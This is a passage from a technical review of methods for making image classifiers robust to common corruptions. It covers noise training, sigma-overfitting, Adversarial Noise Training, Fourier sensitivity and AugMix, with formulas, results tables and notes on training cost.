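At $\sigma = 0.5$, noise training improved corruption accuracy by 10.2 points overall and by 4.8 points on corruptions absent from training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The effect varied across corruptions other than noise. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on frosted glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It did not change on brightness or contrast, and it fell from 46% to 44% on fog.

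Speckle noise was nearly as easy to use and needed only ten epochs. Lopes and colleagues released no weights for Patch Gaussian, so its scores come from their paper, and a difference of about one point from the standard network may not be meaningful.

### What changed since the earlier experiments

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which Geirhos and colleagues trained on one kind of noise and stayed near chance on another. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues used much stronger noise. Ford and colleagues are a closer comparison. They trained Inception v3 from scratch and added noise to every image, with $\sigma$ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues applied their own recipe to the same type of network. Averaging the published figures by group shows where the two recipes differ:

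| Inception v3, JPEG files | 3 noise corruptions | Other 12 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues: standard | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Ford and colleagues: noise-trained | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| Rusak and colleagues: standard | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Rusak and colleagues: noise-trained, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 61.1 | 47.4 |

Outside the noise corruptions, Ford and colleagues' recipe gained 4.0 points and Rusak and colleagues' newer one gained 5.4, so noise training already helped with unseen corruptions in 2019. Most of the newer recipe's advantage is on the noise corruptions. Rusak and colleagues' network also kept a large gain on the JPEG files, unlike Ford and colleagues'. The recipes differ in the starting point, the share of clean images and the choice of $\sigma$, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

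### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, later isolated the effect of the share of clean images. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 (every tenth ImageNet category), with noise on either every image or half of them, and searched for the best $\sigma$ in each case.

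| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

On CIFAR-10-C, putting noise on every training image looks like a good defence only because of the three noise corruptions. Average accuracy on the other twelve is 79.4%, slightly below the 80.1% of standard training. With noise on half the images, it is 83.9%. On motion blur, accuracy was 79.1% with standard training, 72.0% with noise on every image and 82.2% with noise on half.

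Kireev and colleagues explain this by the length of the noise. An image with $d$ values is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and adding noise moves it by about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. When $d$ is large, nearly every draw of noise has almost exactly this length. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ moves it by $0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 2.77$. If every training image has moved that far, training does not directly reduce the loss at shorter distances, including at zero, where the clean images are.

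Kireev and colleagues measured the loss on 1,000 test images as the noise level $\sigma$ rose from 0 to 0.1. A network trained with $\sigma = 0.05$ on every image had its lowest loss just below 0.05, and its loss was higher on cleaner images as well as noisier ones. They call this $\sigma$-overfitting, because the network has adapted to one strength of noise as well as to one type. Foggy or blurred images have no added noise, so they fall in the low-noise range that the network was not trained on.

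The ImageNet-100 figure of 46.7% comes from adding noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to every training image. This was the best $\sigma$ in the search, and also the smallest. It is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit file, so the network trained on practically clean images. Kireev and colleagues attribute its 0.8-point deficit to overfitting, but a difference of that size could also be chance. Stronger evidence of overfitting is that no larger $\sigma$ did better, whereas noise on half the images gained 7.7 points over standard training.

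Including clean images in training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On ImageNet-100, when half the images in each batch were noised, the network's loss peaked at $\sigma \approx 0.2$, where it was about 1.6 times the loss at 0.45. The network did well near both noise levels it was trained on and worse between them.

This also explains why Rusak and colleagues found one fixed level to be enough. Half of their images were clean, so their network trained on two levels, 0 and 0.5. Their network was also weaker between those levels, where ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise lies. It scored 58% on that noise, compared with 67% for a network trained on the test's five levels. On corruptions other than noise, the network trained at 0.5 did better. All five test levels are weaker than 0.5, so this advantage may be due as much to the strength of the noise as to the number of levels. A single strong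 level is therefore a sensible default for unseen corruptions, and several levels are better when sensor noise is the main concern.

Mixing in clean images also improved calibration. The calibration error on CIFAR-10-C was 16.6% with standard training, 13.2% with noise on every image and 9.1% with noise on half of them. On ImageNet-100-C, the errors were 10.0%, 11.7% and 6.1%, in the same order.

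A recent experiment suggests that far fewer noisy images may be enough to protect against the type of noise used in training. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine proportions of corrupted images, from 0% to 100%, ten times each. For Gaussian noise, corrupting 5% of the training images substantially cut the loss on noisy test images. For salt-and-pepper noise, most of the improvement came by 10%, and larger proportions added little. Gaussian noise with $\sigma$ of 0.1 or 0.3 gave the best balance between clean and noisy images, while 0.5 was too strong. CIFAR-10 thus seems to need weaker noise than ImageNet, which agrees with Kireev and colleagues' best value of 0.1 for half-noised batches. But Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network on the type of corruption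 it had trained on, so 5% or 10% may not be enough to help with other corruptions.

### Adversarial Noise Training

Gaussian noise is only one kind of random noise, and a network may be more sensitive to others. Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), also by Rusak and colleagues, searches for the noise distribution that raises the current classifier's loss most, and trains the classifier on noise from that distribution. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, ANT does not fit the perturbation to each image, but draws it at random from that distribution:

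$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\left[J\big(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(x+g_\phi(z)),\ y\big)\right], \qquad \|g_\phi(z)\|_2=\epsilon$$

Here $g_\phi$ is the generator, a small second network with parameters $\phi$ that turns Gaussian noise $z$ into noise of another kind. The formula gives a simplified size limit because the program applies the limit and the clipping together.

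1. **Build the generator.** It has four layers of filters and starts out producing Gaussian noise. In the basic version all filters cover one pixel (1x1), so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours. A second version has one layer of 3x3 filters, which lets neighbouring pixels vary together and produces small clumps.
2. **Fix the size of the noise.** Otherwise the generator could raise the loss simply by making more noise. The program scales each sample to a norm of 135 for the 1x1 version, which is the typical size of clipped Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. For the 3x3 version the norm is 70, to offset the generator's greater freedom.
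3. **Alternate the updates.** The program adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss, then adjusts the classifier to lower it.
4. **Replay old noise.** Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator and 20% has noise from saved earlier versions. The saved versions keep the classifier from losing its robustness to earlier kinds of noise.
5. **Restart the generator.** Every third of an epoch, the program trains a new generator from scratch against the current classifier and replaces the old one with it. This prevents the search from settling on one kind of noise when another would do more damage. Rusak and colleagues found this step crucial.

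| ResNet-50 training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | Without the 3 noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT, 1x1 | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT, 1x1, without replay | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| ANT, 3x3 | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| ANT, 3x3, with Stylized ImageNet | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

ANT makes a network much more tolerant of noise. Rusak and colleagues measured the norm of the Gaussian noise needed to change a network's classification of the median image. It was 39.0 for the standard network, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after 1x1 ANT. For noise from freshly trained generators, the norms were 15.7, 31.8 and 95.4, respectively.

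Little of that carries over to other corruptions. On non-noise corruptions, the 1x1 version beat plain Gaussian training by 0.6 points and the 3x3 version did not beat it, though the 3x3 version raised accuracy on snow from 35% to 39%, perhaps because clumped noise looks like snowflakes. The best result in the table comes mostly from the stylized images, since plain Gaussian noise combined with Stylized ImageNet averages about 50.5% on non-noise corruptions, practically the same as ANT's 50.6%.

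ANT compares more favourably with Gaussian training in Kireev and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-100-C. The 3x3 version scored 57.7%, against 55.2% for half-noised Gaussian training, and its clean accuracy was also higher (85.9% against 83.8%). However, they fine-tuned the ANT network from a trained one and trained the Gaussian network from scratch, which may account for part of the gap. They also note that the generator has a direct connection that passes some Gaussian noise through to its output. ANT therefore overlaps with the test corruptions even in the 3x3 version, which Rusak and colleagues had treated as free of overlap.

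### How a Fourier sensitivity map is made

Training on noise helps classifiers handle blur and pixelation, even though these add no noise, but it does not help with changes in contrast. The best-known explanation treats an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, called its Fourier components. Low-frequency components have broad stripes and carry gradual changes of light and colour across the image, while high-frequency components have narrow stripes and carry edges, grain and fine texture.

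Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured how sensitive a classifier is to each pattern. Let $U_{i,j}$ be the pattern with horizontal and vertical frequencies given by $i$ and $j$, scaled to a norm of 1. For each test image $X$ they computed

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

where $v$ sets the strength of the pattern and $r$ is randomly $1$ or $-1$. They did this separately for each colour channel and recorded the classifier's error rate on the altered images. That error rate gives the colour of one cell in a map, and repeating the procedure for every pattern fills in the rest, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On CIFAR-10 they used a strength of 4 and 1,000 test images. On ImageNet they used a strength of 15.7 and the whole validation set, and mapped only the central 63 by 63 patterns.

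The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on Gaussian noise made it far more robust to high frequencies and slightly less robust to the very lowest, and adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues confirmed this trade-off in a second test with random noise. When they confined noise of a fixed size to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the other two. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) treats maps of frequency sensitivity as empirical and proposes a stricter measure, but it likewise links a bias towards low frequencies to better results under high-frequency noise.

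Training on noise helps with some corruptions and harms accuracy on others because photographs and noise differ in frequency content. Most of the variation in a photograph is at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures fine detail first and leaves broad patterns fairly intact, so a network trained on noisy images lowers its loss by relying on the broad patterns. Perturbations computed against a standard network have proportionally more high-frequency content than a photograph, so adversarial training also makes the network less sensitive to high frequencies.

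Standard training does not discourage a network from using fine detail, which is useful on clean images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30% on images reduced to blobs of colour, and above 50% on images reduced to fine detail that people could hardly see.

This explains much of the pattern in the results. Blur removes fine detail and noise obscures it, so both do less harm to a network that hardly relies on it. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies, which the network relies on more after training on noise.

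Yin and colleagues found more direct evidence using filters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network without noise, behind a filter that removed high frequencies. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on frosted glass blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast, much as it did under noise training. On ImageNet, a filter that removed some low frequencies had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise.

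### How large the fog and contrast losses are

The losses vary greatly from one experiment to another. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training on Gaussian noise.

| Network and test | Images with noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C (Yin and colleagues) | All, $\sigma$ up to 0.1 | 90.0 → 71.9 | 82.3 → 57.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C (Kireev and colleagues) | All, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 88.5 → 71.5 | 76.4 → 58.4 |
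| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C (Kireev and colleagues) | Half, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 88.5 → 78.7 | 76.4 → 66.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C in memory (Yin and colleagues) | All, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 57.2 → 47.4 | 44.5 → 35.8 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet-C files (Ford and colleagues) | All, $\sigma$ up to 0.4 | 52.4 → 52.3 | 35.9 → 35.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C files (Rusak and colleagues) | Half, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 46 → 44 | 39 → 39 |
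| Inception v3, ImageNet-C files (Rusak and colleagues) | Half, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 42.2 → 43.6 | 41.0 → 43.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C the losses on fog and contrast are severe, and leaving half the training images clean recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. On ImageNet-C the losses range from nothing to about ten points. The share of clean images can't fully explain this range, because Ford and colleagues added noise to every training image and saw no loss. The three experiments with little or no loss all used the JPEG files, and the one with a large loss used images corrupted in memory, but the experiments also differ in network and training. Anyone who adopts noise training would therefore need to measure accuracy on fog and contrast for their own network.

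An average can hide these losses. In Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise training raised corruption accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9% but improved mCE only from 100, the standard network's baseline, to 98. Because the standard network made few errors on fog, the fall in fog accuracy from 90.0% to 71.9% with noise training nearly tripled the error rate and added heavily to mCE. Adversarial training raised corruption accuracy to 81.0% but worsened mCE to 108.

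Training on low-frequency noise can fail to fix a network's weakness to low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns in the sensitivity map, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5.

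The frequency account thus predicts the effect of high-frequency training fairly well and that of low-frequency training badly. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail with a modest loss of accuracy, but can't ignore the broad patterns because they contain most of the picture. Frequency also doesn't capture how a corruption is arranged across the image. Fog and fog-like noise can have the same average strength at every frequency and still look quite different.

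However, training on noise does not have to reduce accuracy on fog. In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network on all the corruptions except the one they tested it on. The network tested on fog had trained on noise, but also on changes in contrast and brightness. It scored 90.6%, slightly better than the standard network's 90.0%.

### Combining networks with opposite strengths

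Training on images with altered contrast defends against fog better than training on fog-like noise. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned an AugMix network on such contrast changes. The network improved on fog, frost, brightness and some kinds of noise without losing clean accuracy, but became worse on blur.

They then paired it with a second network that handles high-frequency corruptions, and averaged the two networks' predictions. The second network also starts from AugMix, but they fine-tuned it on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur. In addition, they penalised rough output from its first layer by adding the total variation to the loss:

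$$\mathcal{L}_{TV}(F) = \sum_{i,j} |F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}| + |F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}|$$

$F$ is one of the grids of numbers that the first layer produces from an image. The sum is large when neighbouring numbers differ a lot, which happens when a filter responds to grain. The penalty therefore favours filters that suppress noise before it reaches later layers.

Any pair of networks tends to be more accurate than a single network, so Saikia and colleagues compared their pair with ordinary pairs. The table gives error rates in per cent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100. The corruption error is a plain average, not divided by AlexNet's error.

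| Two AugMix networks, averaged | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
| One on noise and blur, one on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| Same, with the total variation penalty in the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the added alterations, which cut the corruption error by 10.1 points when both networks trained on all of them. Dividing the alterations between two specialists cut it by only another 0.6 points, and the total variation penalty cut it by another 2.5. Someone who can run only one network could therefore try training it on noise, blur and contrast changes together.

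On the full ImageNet-C, Saikia and colleagues added DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered parameters. Their specialised ResNet-50 pair reached an mCE of 47.9 and a clean error of 22.7%, compared with 51.9 and 24.0% for an ordinary pair trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. But the mCE partly reflects training on the test corruptions, because Gaussian noise and contrast are both in ImageNet-C.

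That objection does not apply to photographs of real weather. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on road scenes in clear weather and tested them on vehicles and other objects cropped from DAWN, a set of 1,000 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. The specialised pair averaged 14.5% error and the ordinary pair 16.2%. The specialised pair did better in fog (17.7% against 19.0%) and especially in snow (10.6% against 13.5%), while the two were almost equal in rain. Either pair needs about twice as much computation per image as a single network.

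## Training with AugMix

Training on noise mainly helps with corruptions that affect fine detail, and it can make a network worse on fog and contrast. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each image, improves accuracy on both kinds of corruption. On CIFAR-10-C it more than halves the error rate of a standard network. On ImageNet-C it lowers the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 by 11 to 12 points and slightly improves accuracy on clean images, though the network trained with AugMix also trained for longer than usual.

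### How AugMix alters an image

Hendrycks and colleagues took their operations from AutoAugment but removed those that overlap with ImageNet-C: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which masks a patch of the image. The remaining operations include rotation, sideways shifts and posterising. After the usual random cropping and mirroring, AugMix makes an altered copy of the image in three steps.

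1. **Build three chains.** For each chain, the program picks one, two or three operations at random and applies them to the image one after another. Each operation of adjustable strength gets a new random strength every time, so one rotation may be by 2° and the next by −15°.
2. **Blend the chains.** The program draws three random weights that add up to 1 and forms the weighted average of the three results.
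3. **Blend in the original.** It draws another random number $m$ between 0 and 1, which sets the share of the original image in the final copy.

In symbols, for an image $x$,

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i \, \mathrm{chain}_i(x), \qquad (w_1, w_2, w_3) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$$

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}, \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

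The Dirichlet distribution produces sets of weights that add up to 1, and the Beta distribution produces single numbers between 0 and 1. With the default $\alpha = 1$, all sets of weights are equally likely and all values of $m$ are equally likely, so the original makes up half of the copy on average. A larger $\alpha$ gives more even blends, while an $\alpha$ close to 0 puts nearly all the weight on a single version of the image.

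Take a pixel with a brightness of 0.60. Suppose the first chain rotates the image, so that a dark neighbour with a value of 0.20 lands in this position. The second chain posterises the image and rounds the pixel down to 0.50. The third shifts the image and brings in a bright pixel of 0.80. If the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the blend of the chains is

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.44$$

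With $m = 0.4$, the final value is

$$0.4 \times 0.60 + 0.6 \times 0.44 = 0.504$$

The same four numbers apply to every pixel of this copy. The program then makes a second copy with new operations, weights and $m$. If the new $m$ were 0.9, the second copy would look almost like the original.

Blending lets AugMix use varied alterations without ruining the image. Applying several operations in a row can quickly make a photograph unrealistic, which was a problem for earlier methods that relied on long chains. AugMix keeps its chains short and gets variety by combining them. Including the original image in every blend keeps the result recognisable.

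### The consistency loss

The network makes a prediction for the original image and for each of the two copies. Call these three sets of probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_1, y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{JS}(p_1; p_2; p_3)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the original image. The second is a weight $\lambda$ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree. The copies have no classification loss of their own, so they affect training only through the second term.

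To calculate the divergence, take the average prediction $M = (p_1 + p_2 + p_3)/3$, measure how far each prediction is from it, and average the results:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1; p_2; p_3) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, M), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, M) = \sum_{c} p(c) \log \frac{p(c)}{M(c)}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $c$ runs over the categories. Suppose there are two categories, and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the original and (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7) for the copies. The average of the three predictions is (0.6, 0.4).

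| Prediction | Calculation | KL from the average |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | $0.9 \ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25$ | 0.226 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | $0.6 \ln 1 + 0.4 \ln 1$ | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | $0.3 \ln 0.5 + 0.7 \ln 1.75$ | 0.184 |

The divergence is $(0.226 + 0 + 0.184)/3 \approx 0.137$ nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If the predictions were (0.9, 0.1), (0.85, 0.15) and (0.8, 0.2), the divergence would be only about 0.007 nats.

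The consistency term rewards agreement whether or not the predictions are correct. Three identical wrong predictions have a divergence of 0, so the network also needs the classification loss to learn the right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the divergence as the average amount of information that a category drawn at random from one of the three predictions gives about which prediction it came from.

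The divergence can't grow without limit. An ordinary KL divergence between two predictions becomes enormous if one of them gives almost no probability to a category that the other considers likely, so a single badly distorted copy could dominate a training step. Here each prediction is compared with an average that contains a third of it. The ratio $p(c)/M(c)$ is therefore never more than 3, and the divergence never more than $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. (The AugMix paper gives the logarithm of the number of categories as the limit. This is also correct, but for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet it is 6.9, which is much looser.)

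Hendrycks and colleagues also tried other numbers of copies. Comparing the original with only one copy gave worse results, and adding a third copy improved results only marginally.

### Results on CIFAR, and which parts matter

AugMix reduced the average error of four types of network from 29.0% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 55.6% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100-C. (The averages in the paper's introduction differ slightly from those in its table.) Error on CIFAR-10-C fell for every corruption at every severity. Clean error on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, going from 5.4% to 5.1%.

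Predictions also became steadier and better calibrated. On CIFAR-10-P, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-P, average flip probability fell from 4.3% to 1.6%. Calibration error fell from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean images and from 23.0% to 8.5% on corrupted ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested the parts of the method separately on a Wide ResNet. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
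|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain per image | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains, without consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Full AugMix | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random alterations alone account for 9.9 of the 15.7 points by which error falls on CIFAR-10-C, so most of the improvement comes from the variety of the alterations. Blending lowers error by another 3.5 to 3.9 points, depending on whether the consistency loss is used, and the consistency loss lowers it by about 2. On CIFAR-100-C, blending and the consistency loss strengthen each other, as the consistency loss lowers error by 2.8 points without blending and 3.9 points with it.

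Other research groups have reproduced the CIFAR results. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) trained the same Wide ResNet with AugMix, using three random seeds, and reported 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. This is an error of 11.0%, close to the 11.2% in the original paper.

Wang and colleagues also plotted how a standard network represents altered images from three categories. AugMix spread each category over a wider area than flipping and shifting did, but placed very few images near the boundaries between categories. This suggests that AugMix produces varied images but few that are difficult to classify.

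### Results on ImageNet

With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AugMix reduced the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4% and the mean flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%. The table averages the published corruption errors by group.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean error (%) | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80 | 84 | 77 | 82 | 80.6 | 57.2 |
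| Random chains | 23.6 | 71 | 82 | 73 | 77 | 76.1 | 52.2 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 69 | 68.4 | 37.4 |
| AugMix and Stylized ImageNet | 25.2 | 61 | 70 | 64 | 63 | 64.9 | 38.9 |

Random chains contributed 4.5 of the 12.2 points here, less than on CIFAR, and barely helped with blur. Most of the improvement on blur therefore depends on blending, the consistency loss or both. AugMix did better than standard training on all 15 corruptions. Corruption error fell most on contrast (from 79 to 58) and motion blur (from 84 to 66), and least on brightness (from 65 to 58).

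The flip-rate test is less independent of training than the ImageNet-C test. Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but ImageNet-P includes translation and rotation, which AugMix uses. This overlap doesn't explain the improvement, because the average flip rate still falls from 59.5% to 39.5% without those two perturbations.

The paper gives the mCE of AugMix combined with Stylized ImageNet as 64.9 in its table and 64.1 in its text. The 15 corruption errors in the table average 64.9, so 64.1 is probably a misprint. A classifier trained with the combination makes more errors on clean images than one with standard training, and its predictions are slightly less stable than with AugMix alone.

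Calibration also improved. As corruptions became more severe, the AugMix network made more errors, but its calibration error stayed nearly constant because its confidence fell about as much as its accuracy.

A separate experiment suggests that the consistency loss causes much of the steadiness in the predictions. In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with AugMix but without the consistency loss. Compared with their standard network, the mCE fell from 78.2 to 71.0 and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.8%. The flip rate fell only from 58.0% to 52.7%, about a quarter of the improvement in the original paper. The training schedules differ, so the comparison is not exact, but a term that penalises changing predictions should make them steadier.

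### Does longer training explain the gain?

In the AugMix paper, the AugMix network trained for 180 epochs, while the standard network followed a common recipe that usually takes 90. The extra training could in principle explain part of the difference between the two networks' results.

Longer training does not seem to help a standard ResNet-50. *Robustmix* (2023) reports an mCE of 76.9 after 200 epochs and 78.1 after 600, with a clean accuracy of 76.3% both times. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) reports only clean accuracy, which was 76.5% after 90 epochs, 76.2% after 500 and 75.8% after 1,000.

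The 76.9 is close to the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich reported for this network. *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021) also uses 76.7, although the AugMix paper gives 80.6. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) reports that the published AugMix network scores 65.3 on this more common version of the test, which is about 11.6 points better than a standard network trained for slightly longer. The two scores come from different papers, but training length is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap.

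Whether AugMix itself needs the longer training is a separate question. Both Wang and colleagues and Modas and colleagues trained standard and AugMix networks for equal numbers of epochs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, from standard training to AugMix.

| Test set and network | Source | Epochs | Corruption accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 200 | 74.8 → 89.5 | 95.6 → 95.8 |
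| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | 100 | 51.9 → 64.9 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNeXt-29 | Wang and colleagues | 200 | 47.8 → 65.4 | 80.0 → 78.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 200 | 23.9 → 36.9 | 61.6 → 61.8 |
| ImageNet-100-C, ResNet-18 | Modas and colleagues | 100 | 49.7 → 60.7 | 88.0 → 88.7 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | Wang and colleagues | 90 | 30.9 → 34.6 | 69.8 → 68.1 |

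AugMix raised corruption accuracy by 11 to 18 points on the smaller data sets, but by only 3.7 points on the full ImageNet, where it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The mCE on ImageNet fell from 87.5 to 83.1, about a third of the improvement that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for ResNet-50.

The short training and the small network are both possible causes. A network needs more training time or more capacity to learn from more varied images, and a ResNet-18 trained on 1,000 categories for 90 epochs has little of either. The available experiments do not separate the two causes. Someone with a limited computing budget should therefore not count on the published ImageNet gains, and should compare AugMix with a standard network on the training schedule they can run.

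### AugMix and image frequencies

Training with AugMix and training on noise produce networks with different Fourier sensitivity maps. In Hendrycks and colleagues' maps for CIFAR-10, a standard Wide ResNet had error rates above 80% at high frequencies, and Cutout made little difference. The AugMix network was much more robust to medium and high frequencies and remained robust to low ones.

In Yin and colleagues' maps, by contrast, noise training slightly increased sensitivity to the lowest frequencies. This fits with noise training often lowering accuracy on fog and contrast, whereas AugMix improves accuracy on both. The AugMix map doesn't show which part of the method is responsible, and it covers only one type of network on small images.

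AugMix and noise training can complement each other. Saikia and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned AugMix networks individually, without the total variation penalty. On ImageNet-100-C, fine-tuning on noise and blur cut the error from 40.9% to 32.5%, while the clean error rose from 11.8% to 13.2%. Fine-tuning on contrast changes cut the corruption error only to 39.1%. Part of both gains comes from overlap between the fine-tuning and test corruptions.

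### Settings, cost and software

**Weight of the consistency loss.** The AugMix paper does not give a value for $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues, whose method builds on AugMix and uses the same kind of consistency term, set $\lambda$ to 12 on ImageNet and 10 on most other data sets. At these values the weighted term can easily exceed the classification loss. In the example above, if the first category is correct, the classification loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$, while the weighted consistency term is $12 \times 0.137 = 1.64$.

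A $\lambda$ near 10 is a reasonable starting point, but it is not always best. In Wang and colleagues' tests of their own method on CIFAR-10-C, a Wide ResNet had a corruption accuracy of 88.9% with $\lambda = 1$, 90.7% with 10 and 90.3% with 15. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, however, 1 worked better than 10 in their tests. The four validation corruptions of ImageNet-C are suitable for choosing $\lambda$.

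Hendrycks and colleagues varied the number of chains, their length, the number of copies and $\alpha$ on ImageNet, and the mCE did not change substantially. They also used the same settings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three chains of one to three operations should therefore work without much tuning.

Each training image passes through the network three times, once as the original and once as each of two altered copies. According to Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, the consistency loss needs at least three times the memory per batch. A batch of 256 photographs becomes 768 images, so training may require smaller batches. Making each copy can also take up to nine operations, which slows image preparation.

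In published measurements, training with AugMix takes much less than three times as long as standard training, despite the three passes. Modas and colleagues report 1.20 times the standard time on ImageNet-100. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, Wang and colleagues measured 3,622 seconds per epoch for AugMix and 2,669 for standard training, a ratio of 1.36. But their standard run processed only about 480 images per second, which is slow for such a small network, so loading and preparing images probably took much of the time. With a larger network, the ratio could be closer to 3.

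Training time also depends on the number of epochs. At 1.36 times the standard time per epoch, 180 epochs of AugMix take about 2.7 times as long as 90 epochs of standard training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 20 hours on eight V100 graphics processors, while training a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took an hour or less on one. CIFAR-10 is therefore a good dataset for checking that an implementation works.

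If memory is limited, the consistency loss is the obvious part to leave out, and the classifier then trains on the blended copies with their usual labels. In the Wide ResNet tests, leaving it out raised the error by 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 on CIFAR-100-C. It would probably harm the stability of predictions more than their accuracy, as the flip rates on ImageNet suggest.

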